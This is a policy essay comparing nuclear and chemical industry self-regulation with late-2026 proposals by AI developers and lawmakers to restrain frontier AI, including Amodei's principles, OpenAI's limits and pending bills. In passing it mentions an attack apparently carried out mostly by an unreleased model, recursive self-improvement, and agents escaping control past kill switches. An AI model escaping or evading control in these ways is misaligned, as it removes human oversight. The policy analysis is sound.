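The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 frightened every American utility that owned a reactor, because another accident at any plant might have closed all their reactors. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The utilities' chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

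INPO's warnings were not always enough. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but little changed. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left. Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard account of INPO, concluded that INPO's influence depended heavily on the regulator behind it.

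The chemical industry had its own disaster in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. In 1988 the American chemical manufacturers' association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and dealings with neighbours. Members had to promise to follow the codes, but for more than a decade the association did not require outside inspection.

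Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that American law required the facilities to report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. They found that members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members.

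This is good evidence that a promise without a penalty did little to reduce pollution. It is weaker evidence that the programme made firms pollute more, because they were not assigned to it at random. Dirtier companies had more reason to join and may have found it harder to improve. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent but cut its accidents by about two-thirds. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and embarrasses the whole industry, while most of the harm from steady pollution falls on the neighbours.

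| Case | Who could defect | Who could detect it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939–40 | Any physicist with the equipment | Anyone who read the journals | None, though from 1940 editors could delay a paper |
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | A small number of laboratories | Colleagues, and later university committees | Disapproval at first, then loss of federal grants |
| INPO, from 1979 | A few dozen utilities, none of which could hide a reactor | Visiting inspectors and the regulator | A bad grade, higher premiums, and ultimately closure by the regulator |
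| Responsible Care, from 1988 | Any member company | Outsiders, through the emissions reports | Almost none |

### A threat aimed at the defector

Self-policing does not always need a state behind it. Physicists in 1940 and biologists in 1974 restrained themselves without one. But both groups were small, their members needed the cooperation of gatekeepers or colleagues, and the restraint had to last only briefly. INPO is the one case in which competing companies accepted close inspection for decades, and it had the strongest government power behind it.

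Responsible Care shows that having government regulators isn't enough to make self-policing work. Chemical companies had environmental regulators too, and feared new laws after Bhopal. But a new law would have applied to the whole industry, whether or not a particular company had followed the codes, so each company still had a reason to leave the work to others. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, the regulator closed one badly run plant.

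Four famous cases can't settle the matter. People also remember the disasters that prompted reform better than the many quiet agreements that lapsed.

*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked at six cases, including the fission papers and Asilomar. It proposed five conditions that make an attempt at self-governance more likely to begin: the risk is prominent, government looks likely to step in, the field is small, gatekeepers such as journals support the effort, and so do scientists with strong credentials. These conditions are worse at predicting whether an attempt will succeed. Szilard's attempt failed in 1939 even though the danger was prominent, the field was small and some of the world's best physicists supported him. King and Lenox found no environmental benefit from Responsible Care, although it followed a notorious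 disaster, the industry feared legislation and the largest companies supported it.

Gatekeepers and a credible threat of government action help self-policing most, provided that the threat reaches individual defectors.

- The break-in at Hugging Face made one danger prominent, but developers still disagree about the gravest ones.
- Washington sent mixed signals in 2026. President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that industries could "self-regulate", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Democrats, who take over Congress in January 2027, want new rules.
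- A handful of companies train frontier models, but anyone can modify an open-weight one.
- Journals and conferences no longer control publication. The makers of chips and the owners of large data centres could act as gatekeepers, but they earn more when developers build faster.
- Many eminent scientists support restraint. Some of them work for the companies they would restrain.

INPO was also possible because inspectors could find every nuclear reactor in the country and knew roughly what a well-run one looked like. AI inspectors would lack both advantages, because nobody outside a developer can be sure how many models it is training, and engineers do not yet agree on what adequate control of a very capable model would be.

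### The companies ask for law

Within hours of one another on 30 November 2026, leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes them as begging to be stopped, and reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said the same week that "there is no path forward without regulation". The four positions differ greatly in how much they would require.

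| Who | Who would have to comply | What they would have to do | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Frontier companies | Assess risks, pass outside tests, admit evaluators, and wait before using a new model to build the next | A government able to block training and releases |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Every frontier laboratory | Show that safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold | Not stated |
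| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Countries that join a global pact | Keep AI under human control | Left to governments |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Not stated | Accept regulation | Government |

Hassabis was endorsing a proposal by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, and said he looked forward to working with governments on the balance. Neither his statement nor Suleyman's included specific changes for developers to make.

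### What Amodei would require

Amodei mostly asked companies to act in his first appeal, in September, but he asks much more of lawmakers in his second essay. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

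His first principle would require reports of serious incidents, and a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. This timing matters because existing rules focus on models for sale, and the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased model.

The second would make testing compulsory. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test for dangers in biology and cybersecurity and for loss of human control. The government could block training, internal use or release through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

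Third, every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this, but their competitors can currently refuse, and a company that regrets its promise can narrow the terms.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without people taking part. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

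The last principle would slow the industry as a whole. The government would limit capability rather than computing power, stopping companies from training or deploying models beyond levels set by an agency unless safety had improved to match. Amodei does not propose specific levels, so it is impossible to say whether this rule would have stopped any model that exists today.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow parts of this plan. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Diario TI reports that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Fourteen days is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait he wants the law to impose on everyone. A shorter wait is about what one would expect from a company in a race, which helps illustrate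 why he wants a law.

A confidential Anthropic draft that Politico obtained in October proposed that the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. The November essay uses the looser phrase "unacceptable risk to the public". The choice between these wordings would matter a lot if either became law. The October threshold is close to the one in California's SB 53, which a break-in at a single company would be unlikely to meet.

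Some critics think all of this is too gentle. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that risk reports and audits would have much force. The large developers already test their models, and a company that wanted to write a reassuring report could probably do so within the rules. Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. This objection is strong against the first and third principles, which produce information, but weaker against the second and fifth, because an official who can block a model doesn't have to persuade the company that its report was poor.

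Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further still, with a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a ban or even a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build such AI first, he values the benefits, and he thinks careful companies can build it safely. As thezvi points out, only the first reason would disappear if every country agreed to stop, and Amodei has not made clear whether he would then support stopping.

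### OpenAI's limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Even an AI that did what its makers intended might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and Altman and Brockman argue that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

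OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word an average probability of one in ten (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and is hard to dispute. But two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly at breaking into computers if one has had further training on that task. Scores are also comparable only if everyone uses the same text and counts words in the same way. An agency could use perplexity to decide when to look more closely at a model, but it would be a bad basis for deciding that a model was safe.

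Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's memo leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Those are the parts of a rule that would constrain a laboratory. OpenAI says it wants shared standards because a cautious laboratory would otherwise fall behind, and that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". It also concedes, in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment". If the laboratories exercised that judgment together, they would face the antitrust problem of rivals agreeing to limit what they sell.

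### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", by which he means rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. He wrote that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that these costs don't work for the many small custom models businesses now use.

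The arithmetic behind this is sound. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $40 million. Vice President JD Vance had voiced the same suspicion in September, saying that companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a trojan horse", according to Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?*. *National Review* raised the concern that government would entrench the leading companies "as virtual utilities".

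The simplest reply is that Amodei's law would not apply to small companies, so a business that adapts a model for its own accounts department would have no duties under it. VandeHei and Allen report another reply from safety advocates, that small models can also be dangerous, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. These replies conflict, because exempting small developers answers Sacks but leaves their dangerous models unregulated, while covering them would create the burden he describes. A regulator could reduce the conflict by testing what a model can do before imposing any other duty, so that a small company would face further requirements only if its model turned out to be dangerous.

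One way to judge a company's motive is to ask which of its proposals would cost it money. Two of Amodei's would cost Anthropic a lot. He opposes a federal law that would prevent states from adopting stricter ones, and he wants companies to remain liable in court even when they obey regulations. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. The waiting period would also burden the leading companies most, because they have the most to gain from using a new model to develop its successor.

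Other proposals, such as stricter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, are more convenient for Anthropic because they would hurt its Chinese competitors. They may still be right, but they deserve more suspicion than the rest. Amodei admits in his September essay that his earlier calls for regulation drew accusations of regulatory capture.

AI companies could also shape an agency's tests without bribing anyone, a danger that Sacks's charge does not cover and that exempting small companies would not remove. An agency that sets capability thresholds needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for frontier developers or hope to. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that there must be AI expertise that AI companies do not own. Paying public salaries high enough to attract such experts, and barring staff from moving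 straight from the agency to a company it has tested, would help more than another exemption.

Vance also bluntly told developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." If only one company followed this advice, its competitors could keep building, which is the weakness of any unilateral pledge.

### Congress in December 2026

The House bill closest to these proposals is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would require transparency about risks, incident reports and outside audits. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so a model with 500 billion parameters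 would pass the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. GPT-4chan would have been far below it. The threshold spares small developers, but it measures computing rather than danger, and a copy distilled from a frontier model might take much less computing to train than the original.

Most of the argument over the bill has been about its effect on state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the same three areas. On 19 November Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That could be hard to judge if, for example, one state required faster reports and another required more detailed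 ones.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By the start of December, Congress had still passed no law to restrain frontier developers.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to a federal testing programme before deployment, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed in September 2026 that companies build a "kill switch" into their models. A switch might help with a model on a company's own servers, but it would do little against a copy that had escaped, or against open weights whose new owner had deleted the switch. Other senators have proposed bills to protect whistleblowers and to exempt safety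 agreements from antitrust law.

All these bills will lapse in early January 2027. The new Democratic majorities are large, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, but they are too small to pass a contested law alone. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat votes to override.

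Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory risk frameworks, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate. A narrow law on testing and incident reports therefore has a reasonable chance of passing in 2027. A law letting the government stop AI training is much less likely while the president dismisses the danger.

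### Duties already in force

Developers already have some legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, describe their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

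The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties for newer models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. Its power over a model that a company uses only in its own American laboratory is much less certain.

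These penalties might be too small to deter a lab like the one in the two-lab race described earlier, which gained $2 billion by working fast. Even if the authorities caught every breach, California would need 2,000 violations at its maximum penalty of $1 million each to cancel that gain. The largest European fine for a company with a turnover of $40 billion would be $1.2 billion, which is closer but still less than the gain.

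A power to block a model works differently, because it removes the head start that made haste worthwhile. If the authorities held back a fast lab until its careful rival caught up, the lab would again have an even chance of the prize. It would expect $5 billion − $2 billion = $3 billion, less than the $5 billion it could expect by being careful. This would work only if the authorities caught the lab more than half the time. The size of the prize is invented, but the comparison suggests that Amodei's power to block would matter more than any fine in current law.

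The federal government is putting pressure on state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and cut off some broadband money for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation and so have no effect. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, but federal pressure can work without a court ruling, as it did against Utah's frontier bill. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, and EPIC said the new version had dropped many important safety and testing requirements. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against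 a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Developers abroad

A national law binds companies that operate or sell in the country. The EU's AI Act reaches American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe because the Commission can shut them out of a large market. That threat has little effect on a developer with no European customers, and even less on one that posts open weights on a foreign site. A government can tell domestic hosting platforms to remove the files, but this doesn't affect foreign sites or existing copies.

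Speaker Johnson concludes that regulating in a hurry would lose "the race to China". The worry is reasonable, and its strength depends on the size of the American lead and how much of it a law would use up. If American companies were eight months ahead and a law slowed them to nine months' progress a year, they would lose three months of their lead each year and have none left after two years and eight months. They would lose it more slowly if Chinese developers also slowed down, whether by choice or for lack of chips.

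Amodei would block exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from renting data centres in other countries, and protect American models from theft and distillation. He supports three bills on chip exports, according to thezvi, who thinks Amodei underestimates the American lead. Congress may act on chips before the session ends. Export controls are the part of his plan that a national government can enforce most directly, because a few companies make the most advanced chips. However, chips already in China would keep working, and Chinese developers can learn to do more with fewer chips.

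Export controls also make agreement harder, since the United States would be asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to hold it back. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, describes China and open models as the division underlying the whole debate and notes that Amodei and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have been on opposite sides of it all year. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips, but the tension between export controls and cooperation would exist without him.

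The Chinese government has its own reasons to want careful developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the government's "worst nightmare" would be a Chinese model being used to attack a critical Chinese system. He expects Chinese companies to follow the government's lead (Ruwitch, 2026, *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*). If he is right, American disapproval will barely affect those companies, but an agreement between the two governments could bind all of them.

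The governments have agreed to much less so far. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would let one government warn the other within hours that an agent had escaped, but neither could order the other's company to shut the agent down.
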